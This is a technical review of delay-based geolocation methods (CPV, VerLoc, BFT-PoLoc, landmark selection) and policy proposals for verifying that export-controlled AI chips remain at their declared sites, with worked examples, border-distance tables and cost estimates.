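The researchers report rejecting 9 of 11 decoys, but they list only ten decoys and the claimed site. They ruled out Reykjavik with other evidence. The machine's internet address belonged to a Bulgarian provider, and Cloudflare, an internet services company, handled its traffic in Sofia. Both clues support the claimed location, but neither sets a physical limit on where the machine could be.

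This was an easy test for an export-control check because the nearest decoy that the discs rejected was Mumbai, about 5,300 km from Sofia. Moscow is about 1,800 km from Sofia, but the researchers did not include any location in Russia.

The early test also seems to have timed messages from the rented machine to the landmarks, an approach that relies on a clock inside a machine the provider controls. The researchers got much smaller discs when they instead had RIPE Atlas probes around the world contact the machine. The probes used an open port because the machine did not answer pings.

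For the B200, the researchers looked for the location consistent with the most probes, which revealed the one probe whose registered position was wrong. The other 168 probes placed the B200 within 44 km of the claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoys.

The 44 km figure appears to be the distance between the estimated and claimed positions. The physical evidence shows only that the machine was somewhere in the overlap of the discs, the smallest of which had a radius of 79 km.

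For an older Nvidia chip, a V100, measurements from 167 landmarks placed the machine within 270 km of its declared site and again ruled out all 11 decoys. The nearest reliable landmark was farther away this time, with a disc radius of 298 km. If the owner could use a link that carried signals at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, that radius would grow to about 447 km. Either radius is small enough to rule out another continent, but many borders that matter for export controls are closer than that.

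The researchers store the landmarks, times and responses with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anybody edits the record. They also include the RIPE Atlas measurement number so that others can download the original data and recalculate the region. This protects against later changes to the evidence, but the times are still measured to the machine, not to the GPU inside it.

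## Checking a claimed location when the target may be dishonest

Most of the methods in the previous section estimate where a machine is. An export-control check only has to test whether a chip is at the site its owner declared. This should be easier, but the owner of a diverted chip wants the verifier to accept a false location and controls part of the measurement.

Such a test can reject a true location claim or accept a false one. For a chip, the first error would be a false alarm, and the second would be a missed diversion if the chip is in a restricted place. A looser test makes fewer errors of the first kind and more of the second, so neither error rate is very informative without the other.

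Researchers have designed at least three protocols for this problem. They had websites, privacy networks and blockchains in mind, but proposals for AI chips now rely on their results.

### Three landmarks around the claimed site

*CPV* (Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot) describes Client Presence Verification, a check for websites that restrict services by location, such as online gambling and voting. It tests whether a user's device (the "client") is inside a triangle formed by three landmarks. Verifiable multilateration also uses a triangle, but it needs accurate distances. CPV only compares the delays with one another, so congestion that slows the whole area equally affects the result less.

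Messages often take longer in one direction than in the other. Abdou and colleagues timed both directions between 80 pairs of landmarks. In 55% of the pairs, the faster direction took less than three-quarters as long as the slower one, and in 13% it took less than half as long. The faster direction probably reflects the distance better, so CPV estimates it using the "minimum-pairs" method:

1. Each landmark in turn sends the client a signed timestamp, and the client immediately forwards it to all three landmarks.
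2. Each landmark subtracts the timestamp from the time of arrival. This gives the time a message takes to go from one landmark to the client and on to another.
3. For each pair of landmarks, there are two such times, one for each direction. The landmarks keep the smaller one.
4. They solve the resulting three equations for the three one-way delays.

If *m*(AB) is the smaller time for landmarks A and B, the estimated delay between A and the client is

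*x*(A) = (*m*(AB) + *m*(AC) − *m*(BC)) / 2

In this invented example, the smaller times are 22 ms for A and B, 25 ms for A and C, and 28 ms for B and C:

| Landmark | Landmark to client | Client to landmark | Half the round trip | Minimum-pairs estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 ms | 14 ms | 12 ms | 9.5 ms |
| B | 20 ms | 12 ms | 16 ms | 12.5 ms |
| C | 16 ms | 15 ms | 15.5 ms | 15.5 ms |

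Each estimate is within 0.5 ms of the true delay in the faster direction. However, the estimate for A is lower than both true delays, so it cannot serve as a distance bound. Unlike an ordinary round-trip measurement, the method also requires the landmarks' clocks to be synchronized.

The landmarks also time messages between themselves. They then treat each millisecond as a kilometre and calculate the areas of four triangles, one formed by the landmarks and three formed by the client with each pair of landmarks. The areas of the three client triangles add up to the area of the landmarks' triangle if the client is inside it, and to more if the client is outside.

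In the earlier example of verifiable multilateration, the landmarks' triangle covers 240,000 m². The smaller triangles add up to the same area for the prover inside it, but to 320,000 m² for the prover 100 m south of it.

Real delays never match distances this neatly, so CPV allows a small difference in area. The client also fails any round in which it appears farther from a landmark than the other landmarks are. Sometimes the delays cannot form triangles because one side is longer than the other two combined. CPV then tries again using each round-trip time divided by two, and if that doesn't work, the client fails the round. After many rounds, CPV accepts the claim if the client has passed a large enough share of them.

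Abdou and colleagues prove that a client outside the triangle cannot appear to be inside it just by slowing its messages. But the proof treats delays as exact distances on a flat map, so it doesn't cover errors caused by indirect cable routes.

They tested CPV in April 2013 on 80 PlanetLab computers in the United States and Canada. The computers formed 34 triangles, from about the size of Maryland to about the size of Spain. For each triangle, all the other computers claimed to be at its centre. The claim counted as true if the computer was anywhere inside the triangle, which gave 146 true claims and 2,301 false ones. These were the results after 600 rounds, with ranges where the paper gives slightly different figures in different places:

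| True claims included | True claims rejected | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All 146 | 12–13% | 7–9% |
| Only clients well inside the triangle | 2% | 1% |

"Well inside" means that the client's distance from the nearest side was at least a tenth of that side's length, or roughly 30 km in the smallest triangle and 110 km in the largest.

CPV rejected 1,749 of the 1,803 false claims (97%) in which the client was more than 200 km from its claimed location. It did much worse at shorter distances. If these counts come from the same analysis as the overall 7.3% acceptance rate for false claims, CPV accepted about 23% of the other 498.

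Even these rates are probably optimistic. For each triangle, Abdou and colleagues chose the settings that best separated true claims from false ones and reported the error rates at those settings. Each triangle had only about four true claims, so the same settings might work less well on new clients. The computers making false claims also did nothing to disguise their delays.

Chip checks may be able to use a simpler version of the protocol, which halves round-trip times instead of measuring one-way delays and so doesn't need synchronised clocks. For clients well inside the triangle, this version rejected 24% of true claims after ten rounds, compared with 4.1% for the full protocol, but both rejected 2% after 600 rounds. A verifier has time for many rounds because a chip normally stays in one place for months.

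*Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (Abdou and van Oorschot, 2016) applies the approach to web servers, so that a browser can detect somebody impersonating a website from the wrong place. Web servers, like AI chips, are often in data centres. However, this version locates the first server that answers the browser's connection, which in a chip check would be the host rather than the chip.

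### Checking locations without trusted landmarks

CPV assumes that the landmarks are honest. Kohls and Diaz (2021), in *VerLoc*, drop this assumption. They designed their protocol for networks such as Tor and Nym, which protect users' privacy by passing their traffic through servers in several countries. The servers, or "nodes", check one another's locations, and any of them might be lying:

1. Each node publishes its public key, network address and claimed location.
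2. A fresh public random number determines which nodes must measure each other, so a dishonest node cannot choose its partners.
3. The two nodes in each pair send each other 200 pings containing unpredictable numbers. Each node publishes its fastest round-trip time.
4. Anybody can now average the two times for each pair, convert them to distances and search for the position that fits best. The conversion uses a curve fitted to measurements of 6,042 Tor relays.
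5. A separate calculation finds the overlap of the discs around a node's partners and picks the most likely country within it.
6. Each node receives a confidence score, which is the share of its partners for which the times in both directions are plausible at the claimed distance. VerLoc rejects nodes that score below 0.2.

The score works because a false location is usually closer to some of the partners than the true one. The node cannot speed up its replies to those partners, so the replies look suspiciously slow for the claimed distance.

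Kohls and Diaz simulated 1,000 nodes in 15 European countries, with at least 80 partners for most nodes. When every node was honest, the median error was 103 km, and VerLoc identified the right country 92% of the time. It got the country wrong most often for nodes in small countries. For example, a node in the Netherlands had a 21% chance of being placed in Belgium.

They then made some of the nodes claim false locations in other countries and coordinate their measurements. Without the confidence score, between a third and a half of the false claims succeeded. With it, hardly any did:

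| Dishonest nodes | Honest nodes accepted in the right country | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 815 of 950 (86%) | 0 of 50 |
| 10% | 756 of 900 (84%) | 0 of 100 |
| 20% | 627 of 800 (78%) | 0 of 200 |
| 30% | 476 of 700 (68%) | 3 of 300 |
| 35% | 401 of 650 (62%) | 3 of 350 |

This supports the claim that VerLoc resists up to 20% dishonest nodes, at least in a simulation. However, the paper's headline figures understate how many honest nodes are affected. The paper reports that VerLoc recognised 96% of honest nodes when 20% of nodes were dishonest, but this counts only the 23 that fell below the confidence threshold as failures. VerLoc placed another 150 in the wrong country even though they passed the threshold.

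The real-world trial used Nym, which had 7,469 nodes at the time. Kohls and Diaz obtained usable data from 3,460, but calculated errors for only 943 nodes in Europe. The median error was 60 km and the average was 178 km, because a minority of estimates were far off. Using 40 partners per node instead of 80 changed the median by less than 0.5 km.

The VerLoc researchers measured these errors from the centre of the city each node's operator had entered, so some of the apparent errors may come from false or careless entries. They did not expect anyone to manipulate the measurements, so the trial tested VerLoc's accuracy on a real network but not its resistance to fraud.

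### Allowing for some dishonest landmarks

A regulator would probably run or rent its own landmarks and mainly worry that somebody might compromise a few of them. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) presents a protocol that tolerates a limited share of dishonest landmarks. It is designed for blockchain services, some of which pay people to run equipment in particular places.

To calibrate, each landmark first times its connections to other machines and plots distance against delay, as in constraint-based geolocation. It then draws a rising curve through the outermost points, rather than a straight line, so that the curve follows the greatest distances observed as delay increases.

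A dishonest machine that claims to be farther away than it is can push this curve outwards and make the distance limits too loose. One version of the protocol therefore discards the points with the most distance per millisecond. Some of these points may come from honest machines with fast connections, so Sheng and colleagues then increase all the distances, by 20% in their example.

To check a claim:

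1. Every landmark within 2,000 km of the claimed site exchanges 20 signed messages with the target and keeps the fastest round-trip time.
2. The calibration curve converts this time into a distance limit.
3. For each direction from the claimed site, the verifier calculates how far away the target could be without leaving each landmark's disc.
4. It discards as many of the smallest results as there might be dishonest landmarks, then uses the next smallest.
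5. The largest remaining figure in any direction is the "uncertainty", the farthest the target could be from its claimed site.

For step 3, let *D* be the landmark's distance from the claimed site and *L* its distance limit for the target. The angle *α* is zero in the direction pointing straight away from the landmark. The target can then be no farther from the claimed site than

*R* = √(*L*² − *D*² sin² *α*) − *D* cos *α*

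Suppose a landmark is 300 km west of the claimed site and its limit is 500 km. The target could be up to 200 km east of the site, 400 km north or south, or 800 km west. A second landmark 300 km east of the site with the same limit cuts the westward figure to 200 km, so the uncertainty falls to the 400 km north or south. But if one of the two landmarks might be dishonest, the verifier has to ignore the smaller figure in each direction, and the uncertainty rises to 800 km. The verifier therefore needs spare landmarks on every side to tolerate dishonest ones.

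Sheng and colleagues prove that the target's distance from its claimed site cannot exceed the uncertainty. The proof assumes that there are no more dishonest landmarks than the verifier has allowed for, and that an honest landmark's limit is never too short. Neither the calibration curve nor the bestline can guarantee the second assumption.

The main trial checked 450 RIPE Atlas probes in the United States. The researchers first used 22 and 37 landmarks in commercial data centres, almost all of them in the United States, then 450 RIPE Atlas probes as landmarks:

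| Landmarks | Honest targets with uncertainty under 100 km | Honest targets with uncertainty under 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 20% | 80% |
| 37 | 25% | 85% |
| 450 | 45% | 95% |

When BFT-PoLoc's calibration curve was replaced with the speed of light in fibre, only about 67% of honest targets had an uncertainty below 1,000 km with 450 landmarks. The figure was about 85% with the straight-line calibration used in constraint-based geolocation. Much of BFT-PoLoc's precision therefore comes from assuming that the target's connection is no faster than the connections already measured.

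A test of false claims used 206 probes in Mexico, Canada, Puerto Rico and Cuba, each assigned a false location in the United States. All had uncertainties above 1,000 km, so a threshold at that level caught every false claim. The same threshold also rejected 5% of honest targets when 450 landmarks were used, 15% with 37 landmarks and 20% with 22. With 450 landmarks, raising the threshold to 1,500 km reduced the share of honest targets rejected to 2%, but only 90% of the false claims were caught.

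A fixed threshold like this is too crude to determine which side of a border a machine is on. A machine 200 km from its claimed site could have an uncertainty as low as 200 km and pass easily, even if a border lay between it and the site.

In practice, the protocol also tolerates only a small share of dishonest landmarks. Sheng and colleagues say the calibration stays more than 95% accurate as long as most landmarks are honest, but this figure comes from a simulation of the calibration alone. For the whole protocol with 450 landmarks, they report a 12% error rate when 2% of the landmarks are dishonest. In a network of 37, one dishonest landmark would exceed that 2% share.

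Ignoring a 60-degree sector around the direction of greatest uncertainty improved the results. That may be acceptable for a blockchain, but it would be dangerous in an export-control check if the restricted country lay in that sector.

### Accuracy figures quoted for AI chips

In a follow-up proposal, IAPS cites VerLoc for a median error under 100 km. That figure is correct for the Nym trial, but the simulated median was 103 km. IAPS also describes the result as accuracy "within a 100km radius" in Europe, using 80 landmarks sampled from a network of about 3,500 nodes. This description is misleading in two ways.

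The 60 km figure is the median error, and the average was 178 km. Each node in VerLoc had its own random selection of 80 partners from the 943 European nodes in the analysis, rather than one set of 80 landmarks shared by all nodes. A fixed set of 80 well-placed landmarks might do just as well, but Kohls and Diaz did not test one.

IAPS then says that BFT-PoLoc demonstrated "similar precision" in the United States with 450 landmarks, but the two systems' figures measure different things. VerLoc's error is the distance between its best guess and the reported location, while BFT-PoLoc's uncertainty is the farthest the target could be from its claimed site. An uncertainty of 100 km is therefore a much stronger result than a typical error of 100 km, but 55% of honest targets had an uncertainty of 100 km or more, and 5% had one above 1,000 km.

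AI Frontiers reports that research indicates good accuracy is possible "globally with fewer than five hundred landmarks". If this refers to BFT-PoLoc's 450 landmarks, the evidence does not support the global claim, because the trial covered only the United States and nearby countries.

The original IAPS report mentions recent algorithms with median errors below 10 km when landmark coverage is excellent. The three protocols in this section allow for a dishonest target, and none came close to that accuracy in its trials.

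### From test networks to data centres

Some conditions should be better for AI chips than they were in these trials. Data centres usually have faster and steadier connections than home-based RIPE Atlas probes. Chips also stay in one place, so the verifier can measure them repeatedly. IAPS recommends comparing a chip's results over hours or days and flagging it only if the results are consistently suspicious.

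A curve fitted to slow home connections would be unsafe for a chip on a fast data-centre link, so the calibration should use machines in similar data centres. IAPS suggests a curve that about 95% of the calibration points fall below, so about one connection in 20 would be faster than the curve allows.

Added delay and unusually fast private links can weaken the results of all three protocols. This matters more for AI chips because their owners may have far more resources than the opponents these protocols assume. CPV's threat model assumes a person with a laptop or smartphone. IAPS thinks large international companies might spend heavily on cheating but would not want to be caught, and that enforcing export controls against them requires "exceptionally secure" hardware or software.

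The trials also timed machines that could answer almost immediately. VerLoc's prototype and the BFT-PoLoc trial used ordinary pings, and CPV's clients only had to forward a message. The time a GPU takes to sign its replies would make them suspiciously slow by VerLoc's standards and increase its uncertainty in BFT-PoLoc. Ordinary firewalls could also block the challenges, so IAPS says owners would have to configure their networks to let them through.

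The protocols work best with landmarks on all sides of the target, and CPV cannot work without them. In VerLoc's simulations, 95% of the nodes in Spain that failed the country check had partners located mostly in one direction, compared with about 20% in Romania, which is less isolated. A data centre on a coast, or next to a restricted country where the verifier cannot place a landmark, would have the same difficulty.

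## How many landmarks are needed and where

Confirming that a chip is at its declared site requires landmarks on several sides of the site. One landmark can be enough to show that a chip is outside a restricted country, but the landmark has to be close to the chip and far enough from the country's border.

### The placement rule

On its own, a landmark can clear a chip only if its distance bound stops short of every restricted place. IAPS expresses this as a condition on coverage, in which the shortest distance to a restricted location must be larger than the distance bound. If *r* is the distance from the landmark to the nearest restricted territory, the condition is

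*v* × (RTT − *p*) / 2 < *r*

where *v* is the assumed top speed and *p* is the shortest possible signing time. Solving for the round-trip time gives the slowest reply that can still clear a chip:

RTT < 2*r*/*v* + *p*

If the verifier subtracts no time for signing, it can allow a round trip of 1 ms at fibre speed, or 0.67 ms at vacuum speed, for every 100 km between the landmark and the border. For a landmark 500 km from the border, the limit is 5 ms or 3.3 ms respectively.

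An online article, *AI Compute Governance: Verifying AI Chip Location*, describes a similar rule from the Center for a New American Security, but measures the distance to the border from the chip instead of the landmark. This is safe only if the landmark is at least as far from the border as the chip's claimed site. Suppose the site is 1,000 km from the border and the landmark is 600 km from it. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the article's formula allows a round trip of 6.7 ms. A diverted chip just across the border could be 600 km from the landmark and reply over a straight fibre in 6 ms, so it would pass.

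The rule also limits what any landmark can do for a chip near a border. Let *d* be the distance from the landmark to the chip, *b* the distance from the chip to the border, and *e* the excess delay, meaning everything in the round trip beyond the signing deduction and the time a signal at speed *v* would need. The distance bound is then *d* + *ve*/2. The landmark cannot be farther from the border than *d* + *b*, so it can clear the chip only if

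*e* < 2*b*/*v*

To verify that a chip 200 km from a border is inside it, the excess delay can be at most 2 ms at fibre speed, wherever the landmark is. Adding landmarks does not remove this limit, because each landmark's circle extends past the chip in every direction by at least the distance that its excess delay represents. If every circle extends more than 200 km past the chip, their overlap also crosses the border.

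Several landmarks together can clear a chip that none of them could clear alone. For example, one landmark's circle might cross the northern part of a long border and another's the southern part, without the two circles overlapping on the far side. But at least one of the landmarks must still meet the limit on excess delay.

### Easy borders and hard ones

The table assumes that the landmark is next to the chip in the centre of each city and that the verifier deducts no time for signing. The distances are straight-line estimates to the nearest part of the territory, rounded down because an overestimate would make the time limit too long.

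| Chip's location | Territory to exclude | Distance | Slowest RTT, fibre speed | Slowest RTT, vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hainan, China | 1,950 km | 19.5 ms | 13 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur | Hainan, China | 1,850 km | 18.5 ms | 12.3 ms |
| Seoul | Shandong, China | 370 km | 3.7 ms | 2.5 ms |
| Taipei | Fujian, China | 160 km | 1.6 ms | 1.1 ms |
| Gdańsk | Kaliningrad region, Russia | 60 km | 0.6 ms | 0.4 ms |
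| Seoul | North Korea | 35 km | 0.35 ms | 0.23 ms |
| Singapore | Johor, Malaysia | 15 km | 0.15 ms | 0.1 ms |
| Kinmen, Taiwan | Fujian, China | 10 km | 0.1 ms | 0.07 ms |

Kuala Lumpur is an easy case. The landmark does not have to be in the city, since a reply that took 9.3 ms, as between Osaka and Tokyo, would pass at either speed. If delays are 3.1 times the vacuum minimum, the median that Bozkurt and colleagues measured, a landmark in Kuala Lumpur could clear chips up to about 890 km away at fibre speed and 600 km away at vacuum speed. That range includes Singapore, about 310 km to the south. The ratio tends to be higher on short routes, so someone would have to measure the actual connections.

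But the result depends on which countries are on the list. If Myanmar counts as restricted, the nearest restricted territory is about 830 km from Kuala Lumpur, and the limits fall to 8.3 ms and 5.5 ms. With the same ratio, the landmark's reach shrinks to about 400 km at fibre speed and 270 km at vacuum speed, and the latter is no longer enough to cover Singapore. China also holds reefs in the South China Sea that are closer than Hainan, but they are unlikely sites for a large data centre.

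A landmark in Seoul should be able to exclude China, provided that the chip signs quickly. The verifier must base the time limit on the distance to the nearest Chinese coast, not to the nearest well-known city. IAPS gives the distance between Seoul and Qingdao as about 600 km, which would allow a round trip of 6 ms at fibre speed. But the Chinese city of Weihai is only about 430 km from Seoul, and a chip there could answer in 4.3 ms over a straight fibre.

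Excluding North Korea by timing alone would require a reply within 0.35 ms. In practice, a verifier would probably have to rely on North Korea's poor internet connections, as IAPS does in its Osaka example, but a dedicated cable would still be possible.

Taipei also needs a landmark within the city. In the earlier tests, the closest reliable probe to the rented B200 had a round-trip time of 0.79 ms. That would be fast enough for Taipei at both speeds, but it would leave less than a millisecond for the GPU to sign.

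The same 0.79 ms would be too long in Gdańsk, because Russian territory begins only about 65 km away, on the Vistula Spit. The 1 ms limit given earlier was based on IAPS's figure of about 100 km to Kaliningrad, though the city is actually about 125 km away. A landmark for a chip in Gdańsk would probably have to be in the same data centre as the chip, or connected to it by a short direct link.

Even a 0.1 ms limit may not be enough to distinguish Singapore from Johor, or the Chinese city of Xiamen from Kinmen, a nearby island held by Taiwan. The limit has to include delays from the network equipment, the host's software and the GPU's signature. Some sites in northern Singapore are within 2 km of Malaysia, and light in fibre travels 2 km and back in 0.02 ms. Variations in how quickly the host handles a message could easily exceed 0.02 ms, so timing over an ordinary network cannot show which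 side of the Johor Strait a chip is on.

In a follow-up proposal, IAPS suggests using a denser set of landmarks or adding authenticated satellite positioning for sites near a border. It says the borders between Taiwan and China and between the two Koreas need particularly dense coverage. Because of the limit on excess delay, extra landmarks help only if one of them has a fast enough connection. For example, ten landmarks in Seoul that each receive replies in 1 ms would still not rule out a location in North Korea.

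### When the border does not matter

A verifier needs to distinguish two sides of a border only if the rules differ between them. If a rule forbids the chip in China but allows it in both Singapore and Malaysia, the verifier does not have to tell Singapore from Johor. The relevant limit in Singapore is then 19.5 ms instead of 0.15 ms, which moves it from among the hardest cases in the table to among the easiest.

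Export rules change quickly. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* says that in 2022 BIS first restricted exports to China and a few other countries under arms embargoes, and that in 2025 it extended some form of restriction to all but 18 countries. Neither Singapore nor Malaysia was among the 18. By May 2025, according to AI Frontiers, the Trump administration was already working to replace that rule. A landmark network that suited the 2022 list would not necessarily suit the 2025 list, so a regulator would have to recalculate the limits whenever the list changed.

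A licence can also make an otherwise unimportant border matter. If it allows a chip only at a named data centre in Singapore, moving the chip to Johor breaks the licence, even though Malaysia is not restricted. Conversely, if BIS licenses a chip for use in China, finding it there is not evidence of smuggling. The verifier has to check whether the chip is at the licensed site, which takes much greater precision.

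### Why one nearby landmark is worth more than many distant ones

Suppose 20 landmarks surround a chip, each 2,000 km away, and every reply takes twice as long as light would need in a straight fibre. Each landmark can then place the chip only within a circle of radius 4,000 km, which extends at least 2,000 km beyond the chip in every direction. The overlap of all 20 circles therefore contains everything within 2,000 km of the chip. By contrast, one landmark in the same city that gets a reply in 1 ms can place the chip within 100 km.

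*Selection of Landmarks for Efficient Active Geolocation* (Cho, Weinberg and colleagues, 2024) collects evidence from real networks that nearby landmarks are more useful than distant ones. One study it cites found that factors other than distance are likely to dominate the delay once a message takes more than about 30 ms in one direction. In another, a few landmarks close to the target were enough to locate it to within tens of kilometres. More sophisticated models of delay have not made distant landmarks much more useful, because no simple formula describes how long-distance routes vary.

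A landmark near a chip can still give a loose distance bound if their networks meet far away. Suppose the two are in neighbouring buildings in Seoul, but their internet providers exchange traffic only in Busan, about 325 km away. Each message travels 650 km, to Busan and back, so the bound is at least 650 km if calculated at fibre speed. The landmark could not rule out that the chip is in North Korea or China. The same landmark with a direct link to the chip's provider might get a reply in well under a millisecond.

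The IAPS follow-up therefore recommends data centres that connect directly to the chip users' internet providers. It warns that in regions with less developed infrastructure, providers may send even domestic traffic through another country. It also advises against sites that rely on private backbone networks, which can add delay.

That last recommendation is hard to reconcile with the same document's suggestion that regulators save money by renting servers from cloud providers, because the largest providers carry much of their traffic on private backbones. Renting may still work, but before relying on a rented server, even one in the right city, the verifier should measure the route from it to the data centres it is supposed to cover.

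Putting landmarks near restricted countries creates a security risk. IAPS notes that Chinese agents could probably get physical access to a landmark inside China, and it cites a study in which attackers who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated location by about 700 km. An anti-smuggling check is more vulnerable in one respect. A single quick reply can clear a chip, so anyone who controls one landmark can report a false time and clear a chip anywhere. Requiring quick replies to two independently secured landmarks would prevent this, but it would roughly double the number needed in each city.

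### Choosing landmarks from an existing network

The IAPS follow-up cites Cho and colleagues as evidence that verifiers may need fewer landmarks. Cho and colleagues wanted to check the claimed locations of many machines quickly, because measuring each machine from every available landmark could take a day and flood that machine with traffic.

The study's 780 landmarks were RIPE Atlas "anchors", which run on better hardware and have faster connections than the network's home probes. Its targets were 559 servers run by commercial VPN providers, which often exaggerate how many countries they operate in.

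For each server, they assumed that a message from a landmark had travelled only as far as the nearest border of the claimed country, then calculated the speed it needed to get there and back in the measured time. They rejected the claim if the speed for any landmark exceeded 153 km per ms, the fastest they had observed between two anchors.

Next, they repeated the test with smaller sets of landmarks and counted how often the verdicts matched those of the full pool. They tried several ways of choosing a set:

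- Random selection.
- Selection from as many different cities, countries, continents or networks as possible.
- Repeatedly adding landmarks that were far from others, measured in kilometres or in round-trip time.
- Combinations of these methods.

Small random sets did surprisingly well, but the benefit of adding more soon fell off:

| Selection method | Landmarks | Agreement with all 780 |
|---|---|---|
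| Random | 14 | 90% |
| Random | 50 | 95% |
| Random | 180 | 97.5% |
| Different networks, then distance | 213 | 99.46% |
| Different countries, then distance | 384 | 100% |
| First 100 random, then different networks and distance | 280 | 100% |

The best method used 280 landmarks, or 36% of the pool, although the paper's abstract gives 32%. This would cut the pings for all the targets from about 1.3 million to 470,000. With 213 landmarks, the verifier could still reproduce all but about three of the 559 verdicts.

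The 100% figure comes from a single set of 280 landmarks chosen partly at random. Cho and colleagues warn that a different draw might leave out an important landmark. The set of 384 avoids this problem because its selection method always picks the same landmarks.

Agreement with the full pool also doesn't establish accuracy, because if all 780 landmarks accepted a false claim, the smaller set would count as correct for accepting it too. In every disagreement, the smaller set accepted a claim that the full pool rejected.

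In an anti-smuggling check based on physical limits, leaving out a landmark can only enlarge the area where the chip might be. Some chips that had not been diverted would then fail the check, but no diverted chip would pass because of the omission. A regulator could therefore start with a small network and add landmarks wherever too many undiverted chips failed.

Choosing one landmark per country did worse than choosing landmarks at random, probably because it left large countries with too few. Spreading them across cities and networks did slightly better than random choice. For most set sizes, distance in kilometres was also a better guide to choosing landmarks than round-trip time. A landmark that seems remote because its replies are slow may just have a bad connection to everything.

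### Coverage in Southeast Asia and the Gulf

In December 2022, the RIPE Atlas anchors were heavily concentrated in Europe:

| Continent | Anchors | Cities | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 438 | 270 | 36 |
| North America | 149 | 95 | 9 |
| Asia | 122 | 71 | 31 |
| South America | 28 | 20 | 8 |
| Oceania | 25 | 11 | 3 |
| Africa | 18 | 14 | 9 |

Cho and colleagues do not report how many of the Asian anchors were in Southeast Asia or the Gulf. But an average of just over two cities with anchors per Asian country suggests that many cities had none. This would matter little for Malaysia, where one good landmark could serve a wide area.

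Landmark placement would matter more in the Gulf if the verifier had to exclude Iran. Dubai is about 150 km from the Iranian mainland, a round trip of only 1.5 ms at fibre speed or 1 ms at vacuum speed, and some small islands held by Iran are even closer. A regulator would probably want a landmark in Dubai itself.

Rented servers could fill some of these gaps. By early 2025, Amazon's cloud business had data centres in Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. They would give a regulator known sites to test, though not necessarily fast links to every data centre nearby.

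### Dozens or hundreds

Brass and Aarne estimate in their 2024 IAPS report that anti-smuggling checks worldwide would need at most several dozen landmarks. They would use several for each distant region and one for each major city or subregion in East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia. Regulators could leave out places unlikely to host large groups of AI chips.

The estimate is plausible but preliminary, because the report does not list sites or test them against measured delays. O'Gara and colleagues still consider the accuracy achievable in and around export-controlled countries an open research question.

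The larger figures of 80 and 450 landmarks in the IAPS follow-up come from studies that tried to locate machines or confirm their declared sites. Both tasks take more landmarks than showing that a chip is outside China. AI Frontiers suggests that a network aimed only at countries where smuggling is a concern could be smaller and cheaper than a global one.

O'Gara and colleagues also ask whether these systems could handle millions of chips. The timing measurements should not be an obstacle. Checking a million chips once a day, with 20 challenges each, comes to about 230 challenges a second worldwide, or six or seven a second for each server in a network of 36. Investigating the chips that fail the check would be far more work.

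### Tracing the cost estimates

The 2024 report estimates that the whole system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. A footnote gives estimates, which the report calls extremely tentative, of $1,500 to $3,000 to set up each server, plus $2,000 to $6,500 a year for data-centre fees and maintenance.

These figures are consistent with the total. Thirty-six servers would cost between $270,000 and $810,000 over three years, or about $410,000 to $1.28 million over five. The footnote omits the costs of developing the chips' firmware and of employing people to investigate the results.

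Avellar and Grunewald give a much higher figure. They estimate less than $1 million for firmware development, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. They cite Brass and Aarne's report for this, but it does not give the annual figure, and its $1 million covers the whole system, not just the firmware.

The higher figure probably comes from a later IAPS estimate. Transformer reports that IAPS expects the system to need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, which comes to exactly $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Transformer does not name the document behind the server figures, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Avellar and Grunewald seem to have used the newer estimate and cited the older report. Transformer also attributes to Grunewald's colleagues an estimate that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million.

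| Estimate | Servers | Yearly cost per server | Yearly cost of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brass and Aarne's report | Several dozen (36 in this calculation) | $2,000–6,500, after set-up | $72,000–234,000 |
| IAPS estimate in Transformer | 100–500 | About $25,000 | $2.5–12.5 million |

The estimates differ in both the number of servers and the cost of running each one. Part of the difference in number may reflect a more demanding task, since 100 to 500 is close to the 80 to 450 landmarks in the studies that the IAPS follow-up cites. Transformer does not explain why each server would cost roughly 4 to 12 times as much to run. Better security, staff or faster connections could explain some of the extra cost. Transformer points out that renting existing cloud servers might reduce the cost.

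*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats the lower estimate of "several dozen" landmarks for a total of less than $1 million. The smaller number seems more appropriate for a network that only checks whether chips are outside restricted countries, but the budget should allow for spare landmarks and proper security.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the federal government $12 million between 2026 and 2031 if Congress appropriates the money. This is not an estimate of what a landmark network would cost. Most of that cost would fall outside the federal budget if chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD set up the landmarks, as Avellar and Grunewald propose. Even $12.5 million a year would be small compared with the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Super Micro case.

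## Policy proposals for locating AI chips, 2024 to 2026

The policy proposals differ more on who should measure distances and what should happen to chips that aren't cleared than on how to measure distances.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published two early reports that discuss the idea. *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, covers location verification alongside *operating licences*, which a chip would need in order to run. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, which Burga co-wrote, followed in December 2024.

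In their IAPS report, Aarne and Brass distinguish general geolocation from anti-smuggling checks. They advise chip makers to start with anti-smuggling checks on chips that smugglers are especially likely to target.

In May 2025, O'Gara and colleagues discussed location checks as one of several mechanisms that chip makers could build into hardware. In August 2026, Avellar and Grunewald made delay measurement the first stage of a larger system of checks.

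### The seven-step scheme

The most detailed design is the IAPS follow-up to the 2024 report. It names no authors, but draws on interviews with seven professors, including AbdelRahman Abdou, Katharina Kohls and Zachary Weinberg, who worked on some of the location methods described earlier. A note warns readers not to treat the document as the professors' own view. The scheme works like this:

1. The operator sets up landmarks, mostly on rented cloud servers. It gives priority to countries that legally import many AI chips and to areas near restricted borders.
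2. The landmarks calibrate against one another, and repeat this as the network changes.
3. The chip's owner configures the data centre's firewall to let the landmarks' messages through.
4. The chip opens an encrypted connection to one landmark, and each proves its identity to the other with a certificate.
5. That landmark gives the chip's address to other landmarks within range of the chip's claimed location. Each of them connects to the chip and times its replies.
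6. Each landmark converts its result into a distance, signs it and shares it with the others. The system combines the distances into a region, using the method from BFT-PoLoc.
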